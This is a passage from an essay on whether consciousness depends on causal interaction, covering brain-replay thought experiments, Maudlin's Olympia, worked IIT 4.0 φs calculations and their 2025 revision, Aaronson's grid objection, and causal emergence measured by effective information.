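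Chalmers did without a line between real and made-up states, and this is an attempt to draw one. The scientist still has to decide where the system ends, what its variables are and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai also need a rule for choosing the scale, which they borrow from other theories. They accept that these choices are left to the scientist, but point out that a choice of variables, unlike a mere label, can turn out to be wrong when an intervention fails to have the predicted effect.

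One argument for requiring mutual constraint is that, without that requirement, a lookup table would count as performing the same computation as any system that behaved the same way. This is a good reason for someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of computation, but a weaker one for someone who thinks it comes from neurons firing, whatever makes them fire.

### The brain in pieces

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain* is about that second idea. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and make it fire just as it would during pleasant experiences. Everyone in the story agrees that his experiences depend only on the pattern of firing. Then a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in half.

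The scientists first plan to join the halves with wires that carry each impulse across the gap. One of them, Cassander, asks whether the halves might need to be next to each other for the man to have a single experience. The others reply that neither half could register the difference. But signals would take too long to travel by wire or radio. So they attach a device to each half that gives it, at exactly the right moments, the impulses the other half would have sent. Each half now fires normally, although neither affects the other. Cassander objects again and gets the same reply.

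After that, the scientists see no reason to run the two halves at the same time. They divide the halves into smaller and smaller pieces, and ten centuries later each neuron sits in its own bath with its own attendant, scattered across the galaxy. By then the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without asking why the order should matter. An attendant called Spoilar realises that if one neuron can replace another of the same type, a single firing could serve for many. One neuron of each type, firing once, would then be enough for every possible experience. Such firings already happen in any ordinary head, so the whole project is pointless. And if so little is enough for any experience, Spoilar's own experience gives him no reason to believe that brains and neurons exist.

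Some step must go wrong, but Zuboff doesn't say which. His characters conclude only that Cassander must have been right to some extent. A defender of the dependence claim can point to the step where preset devices replace the links between the halves. Wires and radio links let each half influence the other, so they may preserve the experience if they are fast enough. The preset devices remove that influence, leaving two half-brains with nothing to make them parts of one subject. One could instead place the error later, when the halves no longer run at the same time, but it is hard to see why timing should matter between two things that don't interact.

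The scientists' reply to Cassander is also weaker than it sounds. They ask how a half-brain could register where its impulses came from. It couldn't, and a mouth attached to both halves would still report the usual pleasures. But the devices deliver exactly the impulses that produce those reports, so the reports would be the same whether or not anybody had the experience.

### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turn Zuboff's story into an experiment that uses extended versions of real laboratory methods. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every action potential (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron produces when it fires) in every neuron of her brain. Gidon and colleagues then ask whether she would still see green after each of three changes:

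1. **Replay.** An electrode in each neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides every other influence on it. The connections between neurons, called synapses, still work, but the signals that cross them no longer affect which neurons fire.
2. **Blocking the synapses.** The neurons carry modified receptors that stop responding when light shines on them, so the experimenters can block every synapse in the brain. The replay continues and the firing stays the same.
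3. **Cutting.** Surgeons separate the visual cortex from the rest of the brain and then take it out of the skull, while the replay continues in both pieces. They could go on cutting until every neuron was in a different place.

The participant presses the button each time, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her finger. There are four main verdicts.

| The participant stops seeing green | What would have to matter | The cost |
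| --- | --- | --- |
| At the replay | Neurons affecting one another | The same neurons fire in the same pattern with and without the experience. |
| When light blocks the synapses | Chemical events at the synapses | The synapses had already stopped influencing the firing during the replay. |
| When surgeons cut or remove tissue | The brain's shape, or the distance between its parts | A theory has to explain why a scalpel matters if blocking every synapse did not. |
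| Never | Only the firing | Neurons scattered around the world could together see green. |

According to *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, IIT implies the first verdict, because the replay prevents neurons from influencing one another. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply the third, because moving tissue changes the field. Many other theories don't clearly rule out the fourth. Recurrent processing theory, for example, ties consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex. But if feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a replay could make them fire without it. Global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, seems to face the same problem.

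Defenders of these theories can reply that a replay contains no feedback and no broadcasting, because those words describe one part of a brain affecting another. The reply is reasonable, but it commits them to the dependence claim, which few of them state openly. Gidon and colleagues ask that any such addition to a theory be justified, since it could be an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious.

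They also compare the brain with other organs. If we recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would still pump blood even though its cells no longer affected one another. A replayed stomach would still digest food. They ask why a replayed brain should not also be conscious.

The comparison works if neurons produce consciousness by firing, as a heart produces a flow of blood. A conversation is different, because it requires each person's words to affect the other's. If we record both sides of a telephone call and later play the two recordings in separate rooms, the rooms contain the same sounds as before, but nobody is answering anybody. We can't tell from the heart whether an experience is more like a flow of blood or a conversation.

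Gidon and colleagues think experiments of this kind could decide whether activity or causal influence matters, but it's hard to see how, because the replay fixes the participant's report in advance. Replaying only her visual cortex wouldn't help much, since the rest of her brain would receive the same signals as before and produce the same report. The unfolding argument, a well-known objection to IIT, relies on a similar difficulty. The answer would still have practical consequences. If the replay preserves experience, replaying the brain activity of an animal in agony would make it suffer again. But if it ends experience, a visual implant for blind people that controlled too many neurons might reduce conscious sight instead of improving it.

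### Machinery that never moves

So far, the case for dependence has relied on what a system would do in situations that never arise. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine called Olympia that makes this look suspicious. Olympia can be built for any program that is supposed to produce consciousness, and for one particular input to it. Its water troughs stand in a row in the order that run needs them, so an arm moving steadily along the row makes every change the program would make. By itself, this machine would do the wrong thing with any other input, so Maudlin adds copies of a full computer, which take over if a trough isn't in the expected state. The whole machine now responds correctly to every input, but with the chosen input the copies never move.

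Now suppose that someone jams the connections to the copies. The arm and the water move exactly as before, yet the machine no longer runs the program, because it would fail with other inputs. Chalmers asks in a footnote whether it is plausible that blocking a connection in a static part of a system could change or remove its experience. Maudlin thought it wasn't, and concluded that the mind isn't based on computation. Chalmers says the argument needs its own detailed treatment and doesn't try to answer it there. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, also denies that unrealised possibilities can affect a system's experience.

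The problem applies equally to the dependence claim, which concerns what would happen if someone set a part to a different state. In the online forum essay *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, St Jules (2022) asks readers to imagine being tortured while every neuron that isn't currently in use disappears. Their remaining neurons fire, and they behave, as before. Would they be screaming and begging without feeling anything?

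In a comment on the essay, Derek Shiller replies that a silent neuron makes a physical difference too, since "not firing is as much a thing a neuron can do as firing". St Jules answers that empty space could play the same part in the actual events. Shiller then describes a brain whose neurons appear just in time to affect the next ones and vanish right after. He expects this to look less like a conscious brain, but St Jules thinks it would be one, as long as the signals got through.

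Rejecting unrealised possibilities also has a drawback, because it brings back the problem of the rock. St Jules estimates that neurons in a human brain fire at most 10^14 times a second, while a litre of water contains at least 10^25 atoms, all of them interacting. If only actual events matter, some of those atoms might match the pattern of activity in the brain of a person in pain. Shiller doubts this because picking out the right atoms would probably require very arbitrary groupings.

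A middle position is that parts must actually drive one another but idle parts don't matter. Two replies to Maudlin point toward it. Barnes argued in 1991 that a computation needs a causal history in which the input actively helps to cause what follows, and that Olympia's movements lack one. Colin Klein argued in 2008 that what a system computes on a given occasion depends on the material that carries out the computation. On his account, a system can run a program on some inputs without the extra machinery that other inputs would require. If so, jamming the idle copies need not change anything that matters.

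In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe a case that distinguishes this middle position from the dependence claim. They simulated a network of five neurons with two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on at most one node and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green light and replayed it with a device that monitors each neuron and injects current only if that neuron's voltage departs from the recording.

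When Gidon and colleagues showed the network red light during the replay, the device supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the neurons matched the recording on their own, so the device injected no current and the neurons drove one another as they would have without it. But no neuron could have done anything else. If someone had tried to silence one, the device would have made it fire anyway, so changing one neuron could no longer change another. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser".

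The middle position implies that the experience would continue, since every neuron still works as usual. The dependence claim implies that it would change or stop, although the device only monitors the brain. Gidon and colleagues argue that computational functionalism has the same consequence, because the device changes the system's functional organisation (the pattern of causal roles that its states play). They find it paradoxical that doing nothing to a brain could alter its experience.

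This is less strange than the word "nothing" suggests, because a device that would almost instantly cancel any departure from the recording greatly changes what the neurons can do, just as a locked door differs from an unlocked one even when nobody tries the handle. It is still odd that this difference should matter to how things feel at a moment when nothing departs from the recording.

The middle position has trouble accounting for neurons that don't fire. A silent neuron doesn't drive anything, but its silence can still affect what happens next. A commenter on St Jules's essay gives an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. People who build computers in the game often represent a bit by the presence or absence of a glider, a small moving pattern, so a glider's absence affects the result as much as its presence does. But the commenter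 warns that if absences count as causes, we could draw causal arrows all over a grid in which every cell is dead.

According to IIT, unrealised possibilities matter to consciousness. The swapping pair carries 2 bits about its past even when both switches are off. If someone glues both switches in the off position, they look the same, but they carry no information about the past because they would be off whatever state they had been in before. Gidon and colleagues explain that, for the same reason, IIT allows a brain to have a high Φ (the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness) while all its neurons are silent, provided that they could still affect one another. The counterfactual eraser would greatly reduce Φ even in a brain whose neurons were all firing as usual.

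## How is causal dependence measured, and does more of it mean more consciousness?

A brain and a pair of switches both have parts that affect one another, but presumably only the brain is conscious. Anyone who explains consciousness by causal dependence therefore needs a way to measure how much dependence a system has, not just whether it has any. The most fully developed measure is IIT's system integrated information, φs, which compares a system's effect on itself with the effects of its parts taken separately.

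### Calculating φs

Suppose each switch in the swapping pair from earlier now has a 10 per cent chance of error when it copies the other's present state. A is off and B is on, so the pair is in state 0, 1. The IIT 4.0 calculation, as Albantakis and colleagues describe it, has five steps.

First, the experimenter gets the transition probabilities by intervention, as described earlier. When she sets the pair to 0, 1, the next state is 1, 0 in 81 per cent of trials; 0, 0 in 9 per cent; 1, 1 in 9 per cent; and 0, 1 in 1 per cent. She then averages each next state's probability over all four starting states, weighted equally, to find how likely it would be by chance. For this pair, the result is 0.25 for every next state. The equal weights keep the result from depending on how often the pair visits each state.

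Next she finds the effect that the present state specifies. She scores every possible next state with this formula:

probability × log2(probability ÷ chance probability)

The state with the highest score is the specified effect. For 1, 0 the score is 0.81 × log2(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.37. The other three states are less likely than chance, so their scores are negative. She then does the same for the past, assuming all four earlier states were equally likely beforehand. The state that most probably led to 0, 1 is again 1, 0, with a score of 1.37.

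Because the logarithm is multiplied by the probability, IIT measures these scores in "ibits" instead of ordinary bits. This weighting lowers the score of a system that spreads its influence over many possible states. For example, a switch that copies itself perfectly scores 1 × log2(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1. Adding a second switch that turns on and off at random reduces the probability of the pair's most likely next states to 0.5, and the score falls to 0.5 × log2(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5. Without the weighting, both scores would be 1 bit.

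The third step is to cut the system into parts and replace the influence between them with noise. If the experimenter cuts only the connection from B to A, then A comes on half the time whatever B does. The probability of 1, 0 falls from 0.81 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the loss is 0.81 × log2(0.81 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.69. If she cuts both connections, the probability falls to 0.25 and the loss is 1.37. She has to try each direction separately, because a part that only sends or only receives influence isn't really part of the system. If B copied A but A went on and off at random, cutting the connection from B to A would change nothing, so φs would be 0.

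The fourth step is to find the minimum partition, the cut with the smallest loss per connection it could sever. Without dividing by the number of connections, the search would tend to pick cuts that separate one unit from the rest, because they sever few connections. It could then miss the weak point in a system of two large clusters joined by a narrow bridge. For the noisy pair, the two kinds of cut tie exactly, at 0.69 ÷ 1 and 1.37 ÷ 2. Ties go to the cut with the larger undivided loss, so φs is 1.37. If the losses for the cause and the effect had differed, the smaller one would have counted.

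Finally, the experimenter repeats this for every other set of units and looks for the complex, the set with a higher φs than any set it overlaps. Switches A and B each have a φs of 0 alone, because neither switch's next state depends on its own present state, so the pair is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give a less obvious example with three units, where one unit alone scores 0.04, that unit and a second score 0.17, and all three score 0.13. The two units form the complex and the third is left out, although it interacts with them. The experimenter then repeats the search among the remaining units.

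The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of units. Ten units contain 1,023 possible systems, and there are 115,974 ways to divide the full set of ten into two or more parts, ignoring the direction of the cuts. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has done the calculation on a realistic model of any physical system, and for a brain the answer isn't even defined. The formulas assume that the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Most descriptions of a brain don't satisfy this, because what happens next also depends on what happened earlier. A neuron that has just fired can't fire again for a moment, so knowing that it is silent now isn't enough to predict what it will do next. The formulas also need a finite list of states, whereas a neuron's voltage varies continuously.

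Measures researchers use on patients are therefore proxies for φs or Φ. Barrett and colleagues object to calling them approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on how far off it can be. They add that when researchers tested several proxies on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised one proxy and lowered another.

### Why a perfect mechanism now scores zero

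If the two switches never made errors, the original formula would give them a φs of 2, the highest possible score for two switches. A revised formula, published as a preprint in October 2025, gives them 0. In that preprint, *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a system has causal power over itself only if it leaves itself alternatives (differentiation) and favours one of them (specification).

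Specification is the score from the second step above. Differentiation is −log2 of the probability of the specified state, so it is 0 when that state is certain and rises as it becomes less likely. For the noisy pair, differentiation is −log2(0.81), or about 0.30, and specification is 1.37. The revised φs is the smallest of differentiation, specification and the loss from the minimum partition, on both the cause and effect sides, which is 0.30 for this pair.

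The table gives the results for several pairs. The original φs is the same as the loss from the cut.

| Pair of switches | Differentiation | Specification | Loss from the cut | Revised φs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping, no errors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Swapping, 10 per cent errors | 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| Swapping, 23 per cent errors | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Swapping, 50 per cent errors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
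| Self-copying, 10 per cent errors | 0.30 | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |

The self-copying pair still scores 0, but each of its switches has a φs of 0.15 on its own, so under IIT they would be two tiny complexes rather than one.

In the first four rows, each switch's dependence on the other weakens steadily, from complete to none. The original φs falls with it, but the revised φs rises until the error rate reaches around 23 per cent, then falls. So in the latest version of the theory, more dependence doesn't always mean more integrated information. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, a 2026 study of noisy networks, likewise notes that a deterministic system can be highly sensitive to a cut and still have no differentiation.

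Mayner and colleagues found the same pattern in other systems. A single switch that tends to stay in its current state scores highest, at 0.427, when it stays there 74.4 per cent of the time. They also reanalysed a six-unit network whose reliability they could adjust, and its φs peaked at an intermediate setting. In larger systems, the score peaks at a higher level of uncertainty. By their formulas, a ten-unit system reaches its highest score, 2, when the favoured next state has one chance in four and each of the other 1,023 states has less than one in a thousand. By the same formulas, a system of a million two-state units can't score more than about 16.

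The argument for the change considers a switch that perfectly copies its own state. An experimenter can set it to on or off, and so sees two possibilities. But if the switch is on and nobody interferes, it will stay on forever. Mayner and colleagues infer that the switch makes no difference to itself, because for the switch itself there was never an alternative.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. The chance probability of 0.25 comes from averaging over four starting states, and the pair is in only one of them. If the other three count towards specification even though only an experimenter could bring them about, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't also count as alternatives. Mayner and colleagues could reply that the two terms measure different things, since specification compares the present state with others, while differentiation concerns only what can follow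 from the present state. That distinction is coherent, but they would need to argue that consciousness depends on what can follow from the present state as well as on how that state compares with others.

The revision also makes consciousness depend on chance. If the world is deterministic at its finest scale, nothing at that scale can be conscious. Mayner and colleagues point to quantum mechanics as a source of real alternatives, though they acknowledge that physicists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret it. They also say that uncertainty can arise at coarser scales, because one coarse state covers many fine ones and because conditions outside the system fluctuate. But someone who knew the fine state and the outside conditions might be able to predict what the system would do, in which case it seems odd to say that the system provides its own alternatives.

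Stranger still, making a mechanism more reliable can almost eliminate its integrated information. If each switch in the swapping pair makes one error in a million steps, the revised φs is about 0.000003. Mayner and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where many researchers think activity stays near a boundary between rigid order and randomness. This fits the new measure, but a brain near that boundary might simply process information well, so the fit is little reason to think the measure tracks consciousness.

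### Do more states bring more integration?

The camera has an enormous number of states and no integration, but the two quantities might increase together in systems whose parts interact. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016) examined this in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, using an earlier version of IIT in which Φ measured how much a whole system would lose if it were cut at its weakest point.

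They first proved that a high Φ requires a large repertoire. The maximum Φ rises with the number of units, and a system can have a high average Φ only if it can reach many different states. For example, suppose each of two switches comes on only if both were on before. Then 1, 1 leads to 1, 1, and the other three states all lead to 0, 0. The pair can reach only two of its four states, and when it is in 0, 0, it could have come from any of three states. The fewer states a system can reach, the more often different pasts lead to the same state, and the less can be inferred about its past from its present state.

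To see how close the relationship is in practice, Marshall and colleagues used a program that imitates natural selection to produce 56 small networks, each with sensors, motors and three or four internal units. They selected for networks with a high Φ in their most common state. They then put each network into every possible state and counted the states it could reach. After they adjusted for network size, average Φ had a correlation of 0.668 with that number and 0.452 with a measure of how different the states were from one another.

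With a correlation of 0.668, the number of reachable states accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in Φ. Marshall and colleagues think the rest probably reflects how well integrated each network was. The networks were also tiny, and their designers acknowledge that the results can't be generalized to all systems, because the program had selected the networks for integration. A system of pure noise also has many possible states, but like the camera it has a Φ of 0. Among the networks that received outside input, variety in the sensors' states was not significantly related to Φ, as one would expect if the variety in a camera's states comes from the scene in front of it.

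Holding the states fixed separates them more cleanly from integration. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) looked at three-unit systems that pass through all eight of their states before repeating any. Seen from outside, these systems are equally rich and predictable. Yet their integration, measured by a simplified version of Φ, varied widely and was 0 for some.

In a three-digit binary counter, the first digit changes at every step, the second changes only when the first is 1, and the third changes only when the other two are both 1. The counter visits all eight states in order, but the other digits don't affect the first, so cutting its inputs from them would change nothing. Another three-unit system could also cycle through eight states, but with each unit affecting the others. Albantakis and Tononi also compared each reversible system with one that runs through the same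 states backwards. In more than half of these pairs, the two systems differed in their integration, in how much information their parts carried about one another, or in both.

"Differentiation" has two meanings here. Marshall and colleagues (2016) use it for the number and variety of states that a system can reach from all its possible starting points, while Mayner and colleagues (2025) use it for the uncertainty about what comes next from one particular starting point. The perfect swapping pair has maximal differentiation in the 2016 sense, because it can reach all four states, but none in the 2025 sense. The 2016 study identified determinism as a feature of systems with a higher Φ. Its finding that a large repertoire isn't enough for a high score holds in both versions of the theory, because an unconnected system scores 0 in each. But its correlations may not hold for the revised φs.

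### φs and Φ

In IIT 4.0, φs identifies which set of units is conscious, and Φ measures the quantity of consciousness in that set.

To calculate Φ, a researcher examines every subset of units in the complex. In the noisy pair, switch A is off, which makes it likely that B was off one step ago and will be off one step from now. IIT calls this a distinction. The state of switch B gives another distinction, about A. Relations join distinctions that concern the same units in the same states. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations, and the structure they form is supposed to correspond to what the experience is like.

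A system of ten units has 1,023 subsets that might each contribute a distinction, and there can be many relations among those distinctions. Φ can therefore grow much faster than φs, and the formulas don't guarantee that a system with a higher φs also has a higher Φ. Since φs alone determines the complex, a small set of units could exclude a larger overlapping set that would have had a higher Φ and so, according to the theory, more consciousness. The 2025 revision changes φs but still treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

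Barrett and colleagues dispute that rule, or at least the way people usually read it. One value of Φ describes a single moment. They propose describing a state such as wakefulness or anaesthesia with several quantities, including the average Φ over a period, how much the structure of distinctions and relations changes during that period, and how complex it is. They also say that it isn't clear which aspect of experience Φ measures. Even these quantities may leave out dimensions that matter a great deal in human life, such as a sense of self and the capacity to suffer.

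### Is integration enough?

Albantakis and colleagues argue from IIT's list of axioms that the theory's physical conditions are sufficient for consciousness. They hold that we can conceive of an experience that lacks a sense of time, a sense of self, or any other property not on the list. They conclude that no other property is essential to experience, and therefore that its physical basis needs no other property either.

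The conclusion doesn't follow, because a physical basis may need something that isn't a feature of what it produces. A singer needs lungs, for example, even though lungs aren't a feature of any song. Perhaps experience needs metabolism, or a particular kind of chemistry, though nobody could discover this by reflecting on what experiences have in common.

A more direct way to test whether a high score is sufficient for consciousness is to look for a system that scores very highly and is obviously not conscious. In 2014, Aaronson said in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that he had found one in the mathematics behind DVD players. He allowed that a large Φ might be one necessary condition among many, so his objection doesn't count against the claim that consciousness requires causal dependence.

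Aaronson used an early definition of Φ, based on the noise-injection procedure described above. For each way of dividing a system in two, this definition adds together the effects that the two parts have on each other. Φ is the total for the weakest division, after correcting for the sizes of the parts.

His system replaces a list of numbers with certain weighted sums of them. A version with two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 4, might replace x with x + y and y with x + 2y, with the sums wrapping around to 0 after 4. The pair 3, 4 then becomes 2, 1. If we choose x at random and hold y fixed, the second output is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, so its entropy is log2(5), or about 2.3 bits. If we choose y at random and hold x fixed, the first output has the same entropy. The total is about 4.6 bits, the most that two such numbers could have.

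With a longer list and a larger range of numbers, the same method makes every output depend on every input, so the system has no weak point at which to divide it. Engineers use this kind of calculation in error-correcting codes because it spreads each piece of information across the whole, which lets a DVD player recover data from a scratched disc. Aaronson calculated that the Φ of one such system would be half of its total information content. With about 10^14 numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, its Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain, even though the system only does arithmetic.

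Aaronson argued that other error-correcting codes achieve much the same mixing with sparse connections. He was answering the possible objection that the example treats the system as a mathematical function, when each gate in a real circuit connects to only a few others.

He also found that every division of his original system tied as the weakest after the correction for size. The definition of Φ at the time didn't specify which one to use, although the uncorrected results differed enormously. He avoided this problem by duplicating some of the sums, which mixed the numbers less thoroughly but gave a definite, large value of Φ. He took this as a sign that the definition was fragile. IIT 4.0 has a rule for ties, the one used for the noisy pair above, but it doesn't affect his main objection.

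### The conscious grid

Tononi replied within days and accepted the conclusion. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi went further and said that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it was large enough. An XOR gate is a simple logic gate that comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

Aaronson pointed out that Φ depends heavily on how a system's gates are arranged. Cutting a square grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand connections, so its Φ is roughly the square root of the number of gates. A line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, because cutting it severs only one or two connections. On this theory, rearranging the gates from a line into a square could make an unconscious system conscious.

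Tononi offered a reason to expect the grid to be conscious. When you look at a blank wall, you are still aware of an expanse of places, some to the left of others, some above, some close together and some far apart. He argued that something physical must account for those relations, and that a grid whose neighbouring parts affect one another has the right structure. Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with linking spatial experience to grid-like networks of neurons, which they say no other major theory has done.

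Aaronson replied that a rope also looks extended, with its points in order from end to end, yet IIT denies that a line of gates is conscious. Even if people need a grid-like network of neurons to experience space, that wouldn't show that such a network experiences anything outside a brain. People also need a retina to see, but a retina doesn't see by itself.

Their deeper disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Tononi compared the feeling that a grid can't be conscious to the old feeling that the sun goes round the earth, and said that a theory should be tested against facts rather than such feelings. One fact he cited was that removing the cerebellum, which has far more neurons than the cortex, hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules.

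Aaronson asked how anyone knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious, since it could have experiences that the rest of the brain has no access to. He argued that if we can dismiss that possibility as implausible, we can also dismiss the idea that the grid is conscious. He thinks that clear cases give the word "consciousness" its meaning, as boiling water and ice do for "hot" and "cold". If a new thermometer showed that ice was hotter than boiling water, we would reject the thermometer.

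Tononi's argument is stronger on one point. People who have lost their cerebellum can still report what they experience, which is evidence about what those people need in order to be conscious. We have no comparable evidence about a grid. But the cerebellum evidence supports only the claim that a person's consciousness depends on well-integrated parts of her brain. It can't show that integration would be enough for consciousness anywhere else. The thermometer comparison isn't conclusive either, because we can feel the heat of boiling water, but nobody can check what a grid feels.

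Barrett and colleagues defend IIT differently, by asking what the grid's experience would be like. According to IIT, even if all the gates are inactive, Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. But if the gates stay inactive, the experience never changes, and because the wiring is the same everywhere, it would consist of empty space, without even a sense of time passing. On their set of measures, the grid has a high average Φ, no change and very little complexity. They conclude that, under IIT, the grid has only a minimal form of consciousness, whatever its size. They admit that some people will still find this hard to believe.

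This makes the grid much less alarming, but it gives up IIT 4.0's explicit claim that Φ alone measures how much consciousness a system has. It also works best for a grid that does nothing. A circuit that corrects errors in a stream of data changes state all the time, so any experience it had wouldn't be frozen. One would have to show that the experience was simple in some other way.

The 2025 revision also affects these examples, although Mayner and colleagues don't discuss them. A circuit whose gates never make errors has only one possible next state, so its differentiation is 0 and so is its revised φs. Aaronson's idealised circuits and Tononi's idealised grid therefore don't count as conscious, at least when we take the gates as the units. However, a grid whose gates occasionally made errors would score above 0 again, and those errors would be unlikely to convince someone who doubted that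 the perfect grid was conscious.

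## Can a larger scale have more causal power than the scale beneath it?

A circuit of perfect gates has a revised φs of 0 when we take the gates as its units, but the value might be different under a coarser description. That would matter only if the coarser description could capture causal power that the finer one leaves out. Many scientists and philosophers think this is impossible.

Their reasoning starts from supervenience, the principle that once everything about the micro scale is settled, everything about the macro scale is settled too. If we know which of the 100 neurons in a column are firing, we also know how many are firing. The best-known argument from this principle is the exclusion argument, which Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, credits to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to a column, it runs roughly as follows:

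1. The present states of the neurons, together with their inputs, are enough to bring about the neurons' next states.
2. The neurons' next states settle the column's next state.
3. So the neurons already account for everything the column does next.
4. Events don't normally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce them.
5. So the column's present state causes nothing that its neurons don't already cause.

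The same argument applies to neurons and their molecules, and so on down to the finest scale. If the argument is correct, a theory that locates consciousness wherever causal power is greatest would have to locate it at the finest scale.

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) accepted supervenience but rejected the conclusion. They measured how strongly a system's present state constrains its next one at different scales, and found simple systems in which a macro scale scored higher than the micro scale. They called this causal emergence.

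### Effective information

They used a measure called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records which state follows. Effective information is the average number of bits that the next state gives about the state she chose. As with φs, the states are weighted equally, so the measure doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state on its own.

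Two properties of the transition probability matrix affect the result. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one next state. Degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same next state, which makes it harder to work out where the system came from. For a system with n states:

- determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state when we know the present one) ÷ log2(n)
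- degeneracy = 1 − (uncertainty about the next state when we don't know the present one) ÷ log2(n)
- effective information = log2(n) × (determinism − degeneracy)

Here are the results for some systems with four states:

| What the four states do | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two lead at random to any of the first three states; the other two always lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
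| All lead to the same state | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| All lead at random to any of the four | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Effective information depends on the number of states as well as on reliability. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Both work perfectly, but the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8. A coarse description has fewer states than the finer one beneath it, so it can have more effective information only if determinism minus degeneracy rises enough to compensate.

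### Seven noisy states and a stable one

Hoel gives an example with eight micro states. Each of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself.

When the system is in one of the seven noisy states, we have log2(7), or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty about the next state. When it is in the eighth, we have none. The average uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits. If we don't know the present state, all eight next states are equally likely, so our uncertainty is log2(8) = 3 bits. The effective information is 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bits.

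Suppose we treat the seven noisy states as a single macro state. The system then has two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its effective information is log2(2) = 1 bit. Having fewer states lowers the maximum possible effective information, but determinism minus degeneracy rises from 0.18 to 1, so effective information still increases.

The fine description scores low because it distinguishes between states that have exactly the same consequences. Its score falls further as the number of noisy states grows. With 999 noisy states and one stable state, the fine description scores only about 0.01 bits, while the coarse one still scores 1 bit.

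Causal emergence can also occur without randomness, if enough states lead to the same next state. Hoel describes a network of six AND gates, each of which comes on only if both its inputs were on. The network is deterministic but highly degenerate, and a coarser description raises its effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

Most groupings don't raise effective information, though. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a network of four two-state units. Merging the units into two pairs raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits under one rule for when a pair counts as "on", but lowers it to 0.18 bits under another.

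Hoel compares a good grouping to an error-correcting code. Suppose we use a smaller system, with three noisy states and one stable state, to send a message of 12 binary digits. If each of the four states stands for two digits, the message takes six steps but arrives full of errors, because the noisy states get mixed up. If the three noisy states all stand for 0 and the stable state for 1, the message takes 12 steps and arrives intact.

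### Where does the extra information come from?

The eight-state comparison changes two things at once. It groups the states, but it also changes how often the experimenter uses them. At the fine scale she puts the system into the eighth state one time in eight. At the coarse scale there are only two states to choose from, so she puts it there half the time. We can separate the two changes by using the same weights at both scales:

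| How often she uses each state | Fine description | Coarse description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the eight states 1/8 of the time, and so the group 7/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| The eighth state 1/2 of the time and the group 1/2 of the time, and so each noisy state 1/14 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two scales have the same value in each row. From the next state, we can learn only whether the system started in the group or in the eighth state, and this is more informative when the two possibilities are equally likely. The apparent gain comes from comparing 0.54 in the first row with 1 in the second, so it is due to the choice of interventions.

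This result holds beyond the example. Grouping the states of two variables can never increase the information that one carries about the other, which is a standard theorem of information theory. If both scales use the same interventions, the macro description can therefore contain at most as much of this information as the micro description.

The coarse description sometimes has less effective information than the fine one. Hoel describes a variant in which the seven noisy states lead to one another with unequal probabilities. The fine description then has 0.81 bits of effective information and the coarse one still has 1. But if we set the system to the eighth state half the time at both scales, the fine description has about 1.15 bits, compared with 1 for the coarse one, because it also gives some information about which noisy state the system started in.

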